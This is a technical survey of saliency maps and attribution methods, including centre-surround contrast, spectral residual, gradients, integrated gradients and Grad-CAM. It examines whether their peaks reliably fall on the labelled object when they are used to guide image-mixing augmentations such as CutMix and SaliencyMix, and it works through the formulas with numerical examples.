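# Saliency maps as a guide to choosing training content, and how reliably they locate the labelled object

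## Why a training method needs to know where the object is

A saliency map gives each pixel or cell of an image a score meant to show how much it stands out or matters. Some computer vision researchers use these maps to predict where people will look, and others use them to find out which pixels a trained model relies on. The maps can also be used to prepare training images. A program finds the saliency peak, the location with the highest score, and then cuts, keeps, hides or blends the region around it. This only makes sense if the peak tends to lie on the labelled object, the object that the training label names.

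### Training examples and their labels

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. It is trained on images paired with labels. The usual label is a row of numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the named class and a 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" label). During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the label, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average loss. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its class labels apply to the whole photograph and do not record where the object is.

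A big enough network can lower its loss by memorising its training examples, but it then does badly on new pictures, which is called overfitting. Data augmentation counters this by adding copies of the pictures that engineers have mirrored, tilted a little, rescaled or cropped. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, point out that the practice assumes an altered picture belongs to the same class as the original. That assumption is nearly always right for mirroring, since a mirrored ox is still an ox, but it is riskier for cropping.

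The standard ImageNet recipe trains on random crops that cover between 8% and 100% of the image. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew 100 such crops from each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and compared them with the annotated boxes around the labelled objects. They estimate that 8% of the crops have no overlap with the object and that only 23.5% have an intersection over union (IoU) above 50%, where IoU is the area shared by the crop and the box divided by the total area they cover together. One of their examples is a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both ImageNet classes, so a crop can easily show the barn but still carry the label "ox".

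The 23.5% figure overstates the problem, because a crop can have a low IoU and still show the labelled object. If the ox's box fills a quarter of the picture and the crop takes in the whole picture, the IoU is 25%, though the ox is in full view. A tight crop of the ox's flank also has a low IoU, though it shows nothing but ox. The 8% figure is a better measure of how many crops have the wrong label.

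Cropping can still be useful when it produces some wrong labels. Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, compared these aggressive crops with a gentler kind that keeps most of the picture. In their example photograph of a train, three of the aggressive crops contain no train. Yet on ImageNet, switching to the gentler crops lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer (an image model that processes a picture as a grid of patches) by 0.9 points. When they trained first on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, the gentler crops raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the size of the model. They attribute this to a lower risk of overfitting with more data. The gentler crops also distort the apparent size of objects less, so the comparison does not isolate the harm from wrong labels. Still, it suggests that varied crops can help training enough to justify some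 wrong labels.

### Cutout, mixup and CutMix

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, proposed blanking out part of each training image. The algorithm picks a random pixel, sets a square around it to zero and leaves the label unchanged. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels on a side, they chose a 16-pixel square, which covers a quarter of the image unless it extends past the edge. They wanted to prepare the model for partly hidden objects and stop it from relying on a few telling details. Added to the usual flips and crops, the method reduced an 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 4.72% to 3.99%.

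Mixup blends two whole pictures. Write T and S for the two images, y(T) and y(S) for their one-hot labels, and w for a random weight between 0 and 1. The new image X and its label are

X = (1 − w) · T + w · S

y(X) = (1 − w) · y(T) + w · y(S)

The result looks like a double exposure. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, call this pixel-wise mixing, in contrast to patch-wise mixing, which joins pieces of different images side by side. The positions of the objects don't matter in a pixel-wise blend, because a cat anywhere in S appears faintly in X, and its share of the label matches the strength of its image.

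Position starts to matter with CutMix. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a rectangle out of one image, much as Cutout does, and filled the hole with the same rectangle from another. The image that supplies the patch is the source image, S, and the image that receives it is the target image, T. Let M be a mask the size of the image, with 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. Let r be the patch area fraction, the patch's area divided by the image's area. Then

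X = (1 − M) ⊙ T + M ⊙ S

y(X) = (1 − r) · y(T) + r · y(S)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. So r is both the size of the patch and the weight of the source label. (The CutMix paper writes λ for the target's share, which makes r equal to 1 − λ. Later papers are not always consistent about which share λ stands for.)

The algorithm draws a provisional r uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks a random centre point. It then makes a rectangle √r times as wide and √r times as high as the image, so that it covers a fraction r of the image's area. For r = 0.2 and an image 224 pixels on a side, the rectangle is about 100 pixels on a side. If the rectangle extends past the edge of the image, the algorithm trims it and recomputes r from the remaining area.

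CutMix lowered the error of a 50-layer network on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%, compared with 22.58% for mixup and 22.93% for Cutout. Labelling by area also beat two simpler rules on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but harder. The error rose from 14.47% to 15.89% when the whole label went to whichever image filled more of the picture, and to 15.17% when the label was split equally between the two images. Seven years later, *OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) still describes CutMix as the de facto standard among mixing methods.

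### When the label and the picture disagree

The area rule fails when a patch's area doesn't reflect its content. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a dog as the target, a cat as the source and a patch that covers 20% of the image. If the patch comes from the wall behind the cat, the new image shows a dog and a piece of wall, but its label is 80% dog and 20% cat.

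The usual loss for such a label is cross-entropy, here −0.8 ln p(dog) − 0.2 ln p(cat), where p is the model's probability for each class. A model that puts 99% on dog and 1% on cat, which is roughly what the picture warrants, has a loss of 0.93. A model that puts 80% on dog and 20% on cat has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model to assign a 20% probability to cat on the basis of a piece of wall.

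Uddin and colleagues worry that the classifier will learn to treat the background as a feature of the class, especially because convolutional networks (the standard image models of the time) respond strongly to texture. That is plausible, but the effect could also be milder and resemble label smoothing, a common trick against overconfidence that takes a little weight away from the true class. Uddin and colleagues count label smoothing among the benefits of mixed labels. But smoothing spreads that weight thinly over all the classes, whereas here the whole 20% goes to "cat".

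Label mismatch occurs when a training example's label names something its pixels do not show, or gives it the wrong weight. Nauen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet for CutMix, which pastes a patch from a source image onto a target image and mixes their labels. They used SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, to mark the labelled object in each image, and then compared the CutMix label weights with each image's share of the visible object pixels. On average the two differ by 21.5 percentage points. In 13.3% of the mixed pictures, the patch contains no pixel of the source object, yet that object's class still receives 15.3% of the label on average. In another 3.7%, the patch hides the target object entirely, and its class keeps 45.4% on average. For the smallest fifth of objects, 33% of mixed pictures have an absent object.

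Pixel counts measure evidence only roughly, since a cat's face identifies the animal far better than the same area of fur. Part of the 21.5-point gap may therefore not be error. That explanation is less plausible for the pictures with no object pixels.

### Two meanings of saliency

An algorithm could cut its patch from the cat if it were given the cat's position, but annotating images by hand is slow. According to the relabelling study by Yun and colleagues, five experts needed more than three months just to list the classes present in 2,000 ImageNet images. A saliency map is an easier substitute, because a computer can produce one for every training image without position annotations. SaliencyMix, for example, takes its patch from around the saliency peak of the source image.

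The word "saliency" has two meanings, though. In vision research, a salient region is one that stands out to a viewer. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) restates the 1998 definition by Itti and colleagues, in which a saliency map gives each location in the visual field a single number for how conspicuous it is. *What Do Deep Saliency Models Learn about Visual Attention?* (2023) uses the word in a similar sense, for models that predict which regions are likely to capture attention. A visual saliency detector computes such a map from the image alone, with no label and no classifier to explain.

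In neural network research, saliency refers to how much a region affects a model's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked an image's pixels by their influence on a classifier's score for a chosen class. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) likewise uses the term for methods that assign each pixel a value for its importance to the prediction. Such a map is called an attribution map.

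The two kinds of map need not agree. Suppose the barn in the ox photograph is bright red and the ox is brown. A viewer's eye goes to the barn, and a visual saliency detector may well peak there too. An attribution map for the class "ox" does concern the ox, but it peaks at whatever affects the class score most, which could be grass if the oxen in the training set mostly stand in meadows.

Neither definition mentions the position of an object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to "correspond to the object location in the image." Uddin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a patch around the saliency peak is sure to come from the object and not from the background.

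### What has to be true for the map to help

To get from a saliency map to a better-trained model, a method relies on a chain of assumptions:

1. The map is stable.
2. Its peak lies on an object.
3. That object is the labelled one.
4. The patch around the peak holds enough evidence for the label weight it receives.
5. The resulting examples train a better model than random choice does.

The peak of a saliency map only needs to be stable enough to stay on the labelled object. If a little noise or a change of method moves the peak from an ox to a barn, the map is a poor guide, but movement within the ox does no harm. Stability alone doesn't make a map useful, since a program that always returned the middle of the image would be perfectly stable.

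A visual saliency detector does not use the label, so when a photograph shows several things, it may locate an object other than the labelled one. In a photograph of an ox beside a barn, for example, it can locate the barn accurately and still supply a patch of barn under the label "ox".

Even when the saliency peak is on the cat, the label weight can be wrong because r is drawn at random. A patch with r = 0.05 may contain the cat's whole face, but "cat" gets only 5% of the label. A patch with r = 0.6 around a distant cat is mostly empty room, and it will often include the dog as well.

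Random choice is a stronger alternative to saliency guidance than the cat-and-dog case suggests. Nauen and colleagues found that a random CutMix patch contains some part of the source object in about 87% of ImageNet mixtures. Two early experiments also suggest that aiming the patch may help little. DeVries and Taylor first tried a targeted version of Cutout. For each image, they stored the most strongly activated feature map (a grid of the network's internal responses), enlarged it to the size of the image and blanked out the regions above its mean. This worked well, but random squares of a fixed size worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting. In the CutMix experiments, Yun and colleagues tried drawing the patch's position from a bell curve around the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put their subjects. The error on CIFAR-100 rose from 14.47% to 15.95%. Neither experiment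 cleanly tests saliency guidance, because targeted Cutout hid the important regions, whereas SaliencyMix pastes them in, and a central CutMix patch that captures the source's object is also likely to cover the target's.

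## Saliency maps computed from the image alone

SaliencyMix chooses its patch with a visual saliency detector. OpenCV, an open-source vision library, includes two such detectors in its *Saliency API*, and there are many others. Most measure some form of contrast and differ mainly in what they compare each pixel with.

### Centre-surround contrast

A white cup stands out on a dark table but is hard to see on a white one. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) lists this dependence on the surroundings first among the trends in the field. Centre-surround contrast measures how much a small spot stands out by comparing it with the average of a wider area around it.

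Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, built this into a program inspired by the early visual system of primates. The program first splits the image into brightness, two colour contrasts (red against green, blue against yellow) and edges at four orientations. For each of these seven channels it makes a pyramid: it blurs the image, halves its width and height, and repeats. A pixel at level 2 then summarises a block 4 pixels wide, and a pixel at level 5 summarises a block 32 pixels wide. The contrast is the absolute difference between a fine level c and a coarse level s, enlarged to match:

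|X(c) − X(s)|

*Spatiotemporal sensitivity and visual attention for efficient rendering of dynamic environments* adapts the model to computer graphics and lists six pairs of levels, from (2, 5) to (4, 8). With seven channels, this gives 42 maps.

The program weights these maps so that one with a single strong peak counts for more than one with many similar peaks. A version in the programming language Go, documented in pkg.go.dev's *Package saliency*, does this by rescaling each map to between 0 and 1, then multiplying it by (1 − mean)². A map with a mean of 0.05 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a mean of 0.5 keeps 25%. The program then combines the weighted maps into one saliency map and picks out locations in decreasing order of saliency. The weighting is good for finding the odd one out, such as the barn in a picture of twenty oxen and one barn, but that isn't always what a training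 method needs.

### The spectral residual

Hou and Zhang (2007), in *Saliency Detection*, modelled the background instead of the object. They describe their method as "independent of features, categories, or other forms of prior knowledge of the objects." It starts with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In most photographs the amplitude declines smoothly from broad waves to fine ones, so one can predict a wave's amplitude well from those of its neighbours. Hou and Zhang subtract that prediction and treat the remainder, the spectral residual, as a sign of something unusual.

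The code on the accompanying web page, *Spectral Residual*, shrinks the image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, called I below, and computes

L = ln |FT(I)|

P = phase of FT(I)

R = L − h ∗ L

S = g ∗ |FT⁻¹(exp(R + iP))|²

FT is the Fourier transform and FT⁻¹ its inverse. The filter h replaces each value with the mean of the 3 × 3 block around it, and g is a final blur. exp(R + iP) represents waves with new amplitudes, exp(R), and their original phases.

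Achanta, Hemami and colleagues (2009), in *Frequency-tuned Salient Region Detection*, worked out what the subtraction does in one dimension. For a wave k with amplitude |X(k)|,

R(k) = ⅓ ln( |X(k)|² / (|X(k−1)| · |X(k+1)|) )

If the wave is about as strong as its neighbours, R(k) is close to 0 and the new amplitude is close to 1. In a smooth spectrum this happens to most waves, so the method roughly equalises the amplitudes, and the map depends mainly on the phases. Fine waves, which were weak in the original, become about as strong as broad ones, so sharp edges and busy detail get high scores.

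Two later results fit this reading. Li, Levine and colleagues, in another paper called *Saliency Detection*, report that a version using only the phase performed nearly as well as the full method. *Visual Saliency Based on Scale-Space Analysis in the Frequency Domain* (2016) reports nearly the same performance without a Fourier transform, by running an edge filter over the image, squaring the result and blurring it. Similar benchmark scores don't guarantee the same peak in every picture, but the spectral residual's peak is still likely to land near strong edges, whatever they belong to.

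Hou and Zhang's *Spectral Residual* calls the detected blobs "proto-objects", notes that "in some cases the proto-objects are not actual objects", and leaves a second stage to identify them. A training method that pastes the salient patch directly into another image skips that second stage.

*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) still uses the detector to select patches, which a generative model then edits. According to the paper, an earlier mixing method, GuidedMixup, also relies on it. The paper describes the map as highlighting the regions "most critical to model prediction", but the calculation doesn't use any model's prediction.

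### Frequency-tuned saliency

Achanta and colleagues objected that most saliency maps were too coarse, and that some marked an object's outline more strongly than its interior. Their own method compares every pixel with the whole image:

S(x, y) = ‖ I_μ − I_b(x, y) ‖

The program converts the image to Lab colour, which describes a pixel by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. I_μ is the average Lab colour of the image, and I_b is the image blurred slightly over 5 × 5 pixels to remove noise and fine texture. Each pixel's score is the straight-line distance between its colour in I_b and I_μ. This is still centre-surround contrast, but the surround is now the entire image.

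A two-colour picture shows a weakness of the formula. Suppose an object of colour O fills a fraction a of the image, and the rest has colour B. The average colour is aO + (1 − a)B, so, ignoring the blur,

object score = (1 − a) · ‖O − B‖

background score = a · ‖O − B‖

The object scores higher than the background only if it fills less than half of the image. In a close-up of a red bus on a grey street, the street scores higher, so the saliency peak falls on the background.

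Achanta and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs with hand-made outlines of the salient objects. It had higher precision and recall than five other detectors, including the spectral residual and the model by Itti and colleagues. But a high score on that test requires covering the whole object, while a method that cuts a patch around the peak needs only one correct point. The model by Itti and colleagues looks better by that standard, because Achanta and colleagues found that its highest-scoring pixels lie well inside the salient regions, even though they cover little of them. Its map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for an image 224 pixels on a side, but that is fine enough to place a patch 100 pixels wide.

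### A detector built for a mobile robot

Uddin and colleagues tried four saliency detectors in SaliencyMix and chose one by Montabone and Soto, who had designed it to help a moving robot find people. Their system, from *Human detection using a mobile platform and novel features* (2010), corrected the colours, calibrated a pair of stereo cameras and divided the scene by depth. It then computed features from a saliency map and passed them to a neural network to classify. The saliency step never had to find a person by itself, because the system also used depth information and a trained classifier.

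The saliency step is again centre-surround contrast, but at the original resolution instead of in a pyramid. Averaging a large window around every pixel would normally be slow. The program avoids this with an integral image, a table Q in which each entry holds the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that position. The sum over any rectangle is then

Q(bottom right) − Q(top right) − Q(bottom left) + Q(top left)

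which takes four look-ups however large the rectangle is. The whole system ran at 15 frames per second on the robot.

If a pixel is brighter than the average of its surroundings, the difference goes into an "on" map, and if it is darker, into an "off" map. The header file of the original code, Montabone's *saliency.h* (2008), lists functions that mix these maps across window sizes and then with each other. The Go version uses six window sizes, with radii doubling from 1 pixel to 32, according to pkg.go.dev. The small windows respond to fine detail, and the large ones fill in the interior of bigger shapes. Both this code and the spectral residual use only brightness, so neither finds any contrast between a red barn and a green field of equal brightness.

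### Detectors trained on human-drawn masks

*Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey, notes that pixel-level contrast is often not enough to outline whole objects. A learned salient-object detector replaces the contrast formula with a neural network trained on images in which people have outlined whatever stands out. BASNet (2019), one of the four saliency methods that Uddin and colleagues tried, is a detector of this kind. *Boundary-Aware Segmentation Network for Mobile and Web Applications* (2021) describes an extended version. One network predicts the probability that each pixel belongs to the salient object, and a second refines the prediction. The training loss combines penalties for wrong pixels, for patches whose structure differs from the human mask, and for poor overall overlap with the mask.

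A network like this can learn that people tend to outline whole animals and ignore bright patches of sky, but what it finds depends on the masks it was trained on. In its developers' tests, BASNet also gave competitive results at outlining camouflaged objects, so the same design can find objects that blend in as well as those that stand out.

Uddin and colleagues preferred untrained detectors, arguing that learned ones are biased towards their training data and limited to specific objects. That concern seems fair. They also call untrained detectors scale-invariant. This is doubtful for the spectral residual, because the size to which the program shrinks the image affects whether the map shows mainly fine or coarse structure.

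BASNet doesn't receive the class label either. Its masks mark the salient object, whatever that object happens to be.

### A hare beside a road sign

Take a grey photograph labelled "hare", with brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Dry grass fills most of the picture, the hare is only slightly lighter than the grass, and there is a small white road sign behind it. The average brightness is

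0.78 · 100 + 0.20 · 110 + 0.02 · 240 = 104.8

and the frequency-tuned score, again ignoring the blur, is each region's distance from that average.

| Region | Share of image | Brightness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | 78% | 100 | 4.8 |
| Hare | 20% | 110 | 5.2 |
| Sign | 2% | 240 | 135.2 |

The sign scores 26 times as high as the hare, which scores barely higher than the grass. Centre-surround contrast gives a similar result, since the sign differs from the grass by 140 and the hare by 10. The edge filter that imitates the spectral residual widens the gap, because squaring turns those differences into 19,600 and 100.

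Removing the sign might not be enough. If grass replaces it, the average brightness falls to 102 and the hare scores 8, but a sunlit tuft of grass at 120 scores 18. Achanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all saliency detectors, can fail when the object of interest has little contrast with its background. BASNet might do better if its training masks included enough animals, or it might outline the sign.

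A peak on the sign is correct for some purposes, such as guiding a driver's attention. But ImageNet has classes for both hares and street signs, so the same photograph could carry either label. None of these detectors receives the label, so the peak would stay on the sign even if the label were "hare". These detectors can therefore find the labelled object only to the extent that labelled objects tend to be the conspicuous ones.

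### Fixations, masks and the middle of the picture

The usual tests of saliency detectors don't measure how often that is the case. Many compare the map with eye fixations, the places where people's gaze rested while they viewed the picture. One common score, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixated pixels. A score of 1 means those pixels are, on average, one standard deviation more salient than the image's mean. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh note that the model by Itti and colleagues works mainly for free viewing, in which people have no task, and that search calls for other models. Finding the labelled object is closer to search than to free viewing.

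Other tests use object masks, including one by Achanta and colleagues. Its 1,000 photographs came from a collection by Liu et al. (2007), described in *Learning to Detect a Salient Object*, for which nine people drew boxes around whatever stood out to them, without a class label to go by. Such a collection probably also favours pictures with one obvious subject, which is easier to locate than an ox in a photograph that also shows a barn and a fence.

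Detectors tend to score better on both kinds of test when they highlight the middle of the picture, because people tend to look there and photographers tend to put their subjects there. Some developers build this centre bias into the detector. *Unsupervised Foveal Vision Neural Networks with Top-Down Attention* (2020) weights the map with a bell curve around the centre, and the Go version offers the same option, with a default standard deviation of 35% of the image's shorter side. On a square image this multiplies the score by 0.36 at the middle of an edge and by 0.13 in a corner. Even with the hare at the centre and the sign in the extreme corner, the sign would still score higher, at 17.6 to the hare's 5.2.

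Other detectors favour the middle indirectly, by treating the border as background. Boolean Map Saliency, as pkg.go.dev describes it, thresholds the image at several levels and activates only the regions that do not touch the border. This makes it more likely to miss an object that the frame cuts off, such as a hare whose feet are out of shot. Favouring the middle, directly or indirectly, can raise a detector's score without improving how it measures contrast, so a fair test also reports the centre baseline, which is the score from always pointing at the middle.

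In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) found that models trained to predict fixations on one dataset performed about 40% worse on another. Training on more varied data did not close the gap, and they attribute nearly 60% of it to biases specific to each dataset. Their own model has fewer than 20 parameters per dataset, for properties such as the centre bias and the spread of fixations. Adjusting only these parameters accounted for more than 75% of the gap, and 50 samples were enough for much of the improvement.

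The untrained detectors have no training set to overfit, but their developers still chose the window sizes, the blurs and the photographs on which to report results. The 40% drop also occurred between datasets that all record where people look. Moving from fixations to the labelled objects in ImageNet changes both the photographs and the target, so a good score for predicting fixations is weak evidence that the map's peak will fall on the labelled object.

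## Saliency maps computed from a trained classifier

In the photograph of a hare beside a road sign, a visual saliency detector gives the sign the highest score even when the label is "hare". An attribution map can be better at locating the hare because it is computed from a trained classifier's score for one chosen class, here "hare".

A classifier's last layer produces a score S_c for every class c, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

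p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Most attribution maps trace S_c back to parts of the image. Some use derivatives or the network's internal feature maps, and others hide parts of the image and rerun the classifier. Vision transformers also have attention weights, which many people read as a saliency map.

### The input gradient

Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score in the neighbourhood of an image I₀ by a linear function:

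S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the input gradient. It has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and the entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the weight updates during training, finds all the entries in one backward pass through the network. The map then keeps the largest magnitude at each pixel:

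M(i, j) = max over colour channels of |w(i, j, channel)|

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest a reason to drop the gradient's sign for photographs. A white ball on a dark background would have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, though both are evidence of a ball.

### The gradient of the loss

Some augmentation methods differentiate the training loss instead of the class score. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, for instance, use the size of the loss gradient at each pixel as their saliency map. The two gradients sound interchangeable, but they can have different peaks. For a one-hot label y, the loss is −ln p_y, and its gradient is

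∂L/∂x = −(1 − p_y) · ∂S_y/∂x + Σ_{k≠y} p_k · ∂S_k/∂x

The second term depends on the scores of all the other classes. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the ox photograph a 90% probability of "ox" and 10% of "barn". One pixel on the ox affects only the ox score, and another on the barn affects only the barn score.

| Pixel | Gradient of ox score | Gradient of barn score | Gradient of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
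| On the ox | 3 | 0 | −0.1 · 3 = −0.3 |
| On the barn | 0 | 4 | 0.1 · 4 = 0.4 |

The class-score map peaks on the ox, while the loss map, which uses magnitudes, peaks on the barn. The loss map is useful for finding the pixels that could most easily change the loss, but it is a poor guide to where the ox is.

Differentiating the probability p_y has the same drawback, because ∂p_y/∂x equals −p_y · ∂L/∂x and so peaks in the same place. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities in a related technique that generates an image to maximise a class score, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to focus on the class in question.

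The loss gradient also shrinks as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the labelled class. At a 99.9% probability of "ox", both values in the last column would be 100 times smaller. The location of the peak would not change, but a method that compares raw saliency values between two images would favour the image whose label gets the lower probability, unless it rescales the maps first.

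### Noise and saturation

Input gradients tend to look grainy. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the gradient at a single pixel still changed sharply. They also found that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, which can make a map look almost entirely black, so they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile.

Capping the outliers is harmless when the map is only a picture in a paper. Outliers are a bigger problem for a method that uses the saliency peak, because the peak is the most extreme outlier. Capping doesn't solve this, since about 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image would then share the maximum value.

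SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_c(x + ε), with fresh noise ε drawn from N(0, σ²) for each copy

Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the best balance between sharpness and structure, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged this by eye because there was no correct map to compare with. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. In the extreme case of a black pixel, half of the noise values would make it darker than black.

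Averaging does little about saturation, which occurs when a feature has already raised the score as far as it can. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, but changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, hardly changes this. If x ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that range, only 0.6% of the copies fall below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

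Gradient times input is another simple variant:

a_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

In a linear model, this is exactly the contribution of input i to the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that it matches, up to a scaling factor, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that redistributes the score backwards layer by layer. It doesn't solve the saturation problem, since 2 · 0 is still 0.

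Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually black, to the actual image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network's output for the chosen class. For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 while 2α is below 1 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.5, and

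IG = (2 − 0) · 0.5 = 1

which is the whole rise in the output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the full value of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change from the baseline, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", though they argued that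 integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but that uniqueness does hold under four other sets of axioms. These results concern how a score is divided, so they don't guarantee that the largest share falls on the labelled object.

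The factor (x_i − x′_i) is more of a practical concern. With a black baseline, it is zero at every black pixel, so the coat of a black ox gets no attribution, however important it is. Gradient times input also gives no attribution wherever the encoded pixel value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The peak can also fall on an object's edge. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a retinal photograph, the edges of the lesions got positive values and the interiors negative ones. A patch centred on such a peak would lie partly outside the lesion.

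### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Another way to get cleaner maps is to change the backward pass itself. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, start from a single activation inside the network, set the others in its layer to zero and work down to the pixels. Each layer takes up to three steps:

1. Unpool. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. The program records where that value was and puts the signal back there.
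2. Rectify. It sets negative signals to zero.
3. Filter. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure, called deconvolution, matches the ordinary gradient except at the ReLUs. The gradient passes back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, whereas deconvolution passes the backward signal if that signal is itself positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both conditions and called the method guided backpropagation.

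| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps with clear eyes, stripes and outlines. But it discards negative signals at every ReLU, and with them the evidence against a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical for a photograph containing both animals. A training method that used it to find the labelled object would do little better than one that used a visual saliency detector.

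### CAM and Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps A_k, each of which records where some learned pattern appears. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks in which the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of these maps. With Z cells in each map,

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} A_k(i, j)

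The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the same score is also the average of a single map:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c · A_k(i, j)

M_c is the class activation map, or CAM. Its cells divide up the class score exactly, apart from a constant term, and computing it takes almost no work beyond the forward pass. However, the network must have this structure. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of several well-known networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

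Grad-CAM removes that restriction by using gradients to work out the weights. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over all the cells of a feature map, then combine the maps:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c · A_k )

On a network with the structure that CAM needs, this gives the same map up to a constant factor. On other convolutional networks it is an approximation, but it needs no retraining.

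A tiny example shows how the class enters the calculation. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, one active mainly in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right:

A₁ = [4, 1; 0, 0]

A₂ = [0, 0; 1, 4]

The semicolon separates the two rows. Suppose the gradients of the ox score are 3, 1, 2 and 2 in the four cells of A₁, and −1, −2, 0 and −1 in those of A₂. Their averages give the weights 2 and −1, so

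2A₁ − A₂ = [8, 2; −1, −4]

and after the ReLU the ox map is [8, 2; 0, 0], with its peak in the top left. If the barn score has the opposite weights, −1 and 2, the same feature maps give [0, 0; 2, 8], and the peak moves to the bottom right. The positions come from the feature maps, and the class only determines how much each map counts. If no feature map separates the ox from the grass around it, no choice of weights can do so.

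The final ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well boxes drawn around the highlighted area match the labelled object, and found that removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. A method that uses only the peak benefits less from the ReLU, which doesn't change the location of the highest cell as long as that cell is positive. If every cell is negative, the ReLU sets the whole map to zero, leaving no peak.

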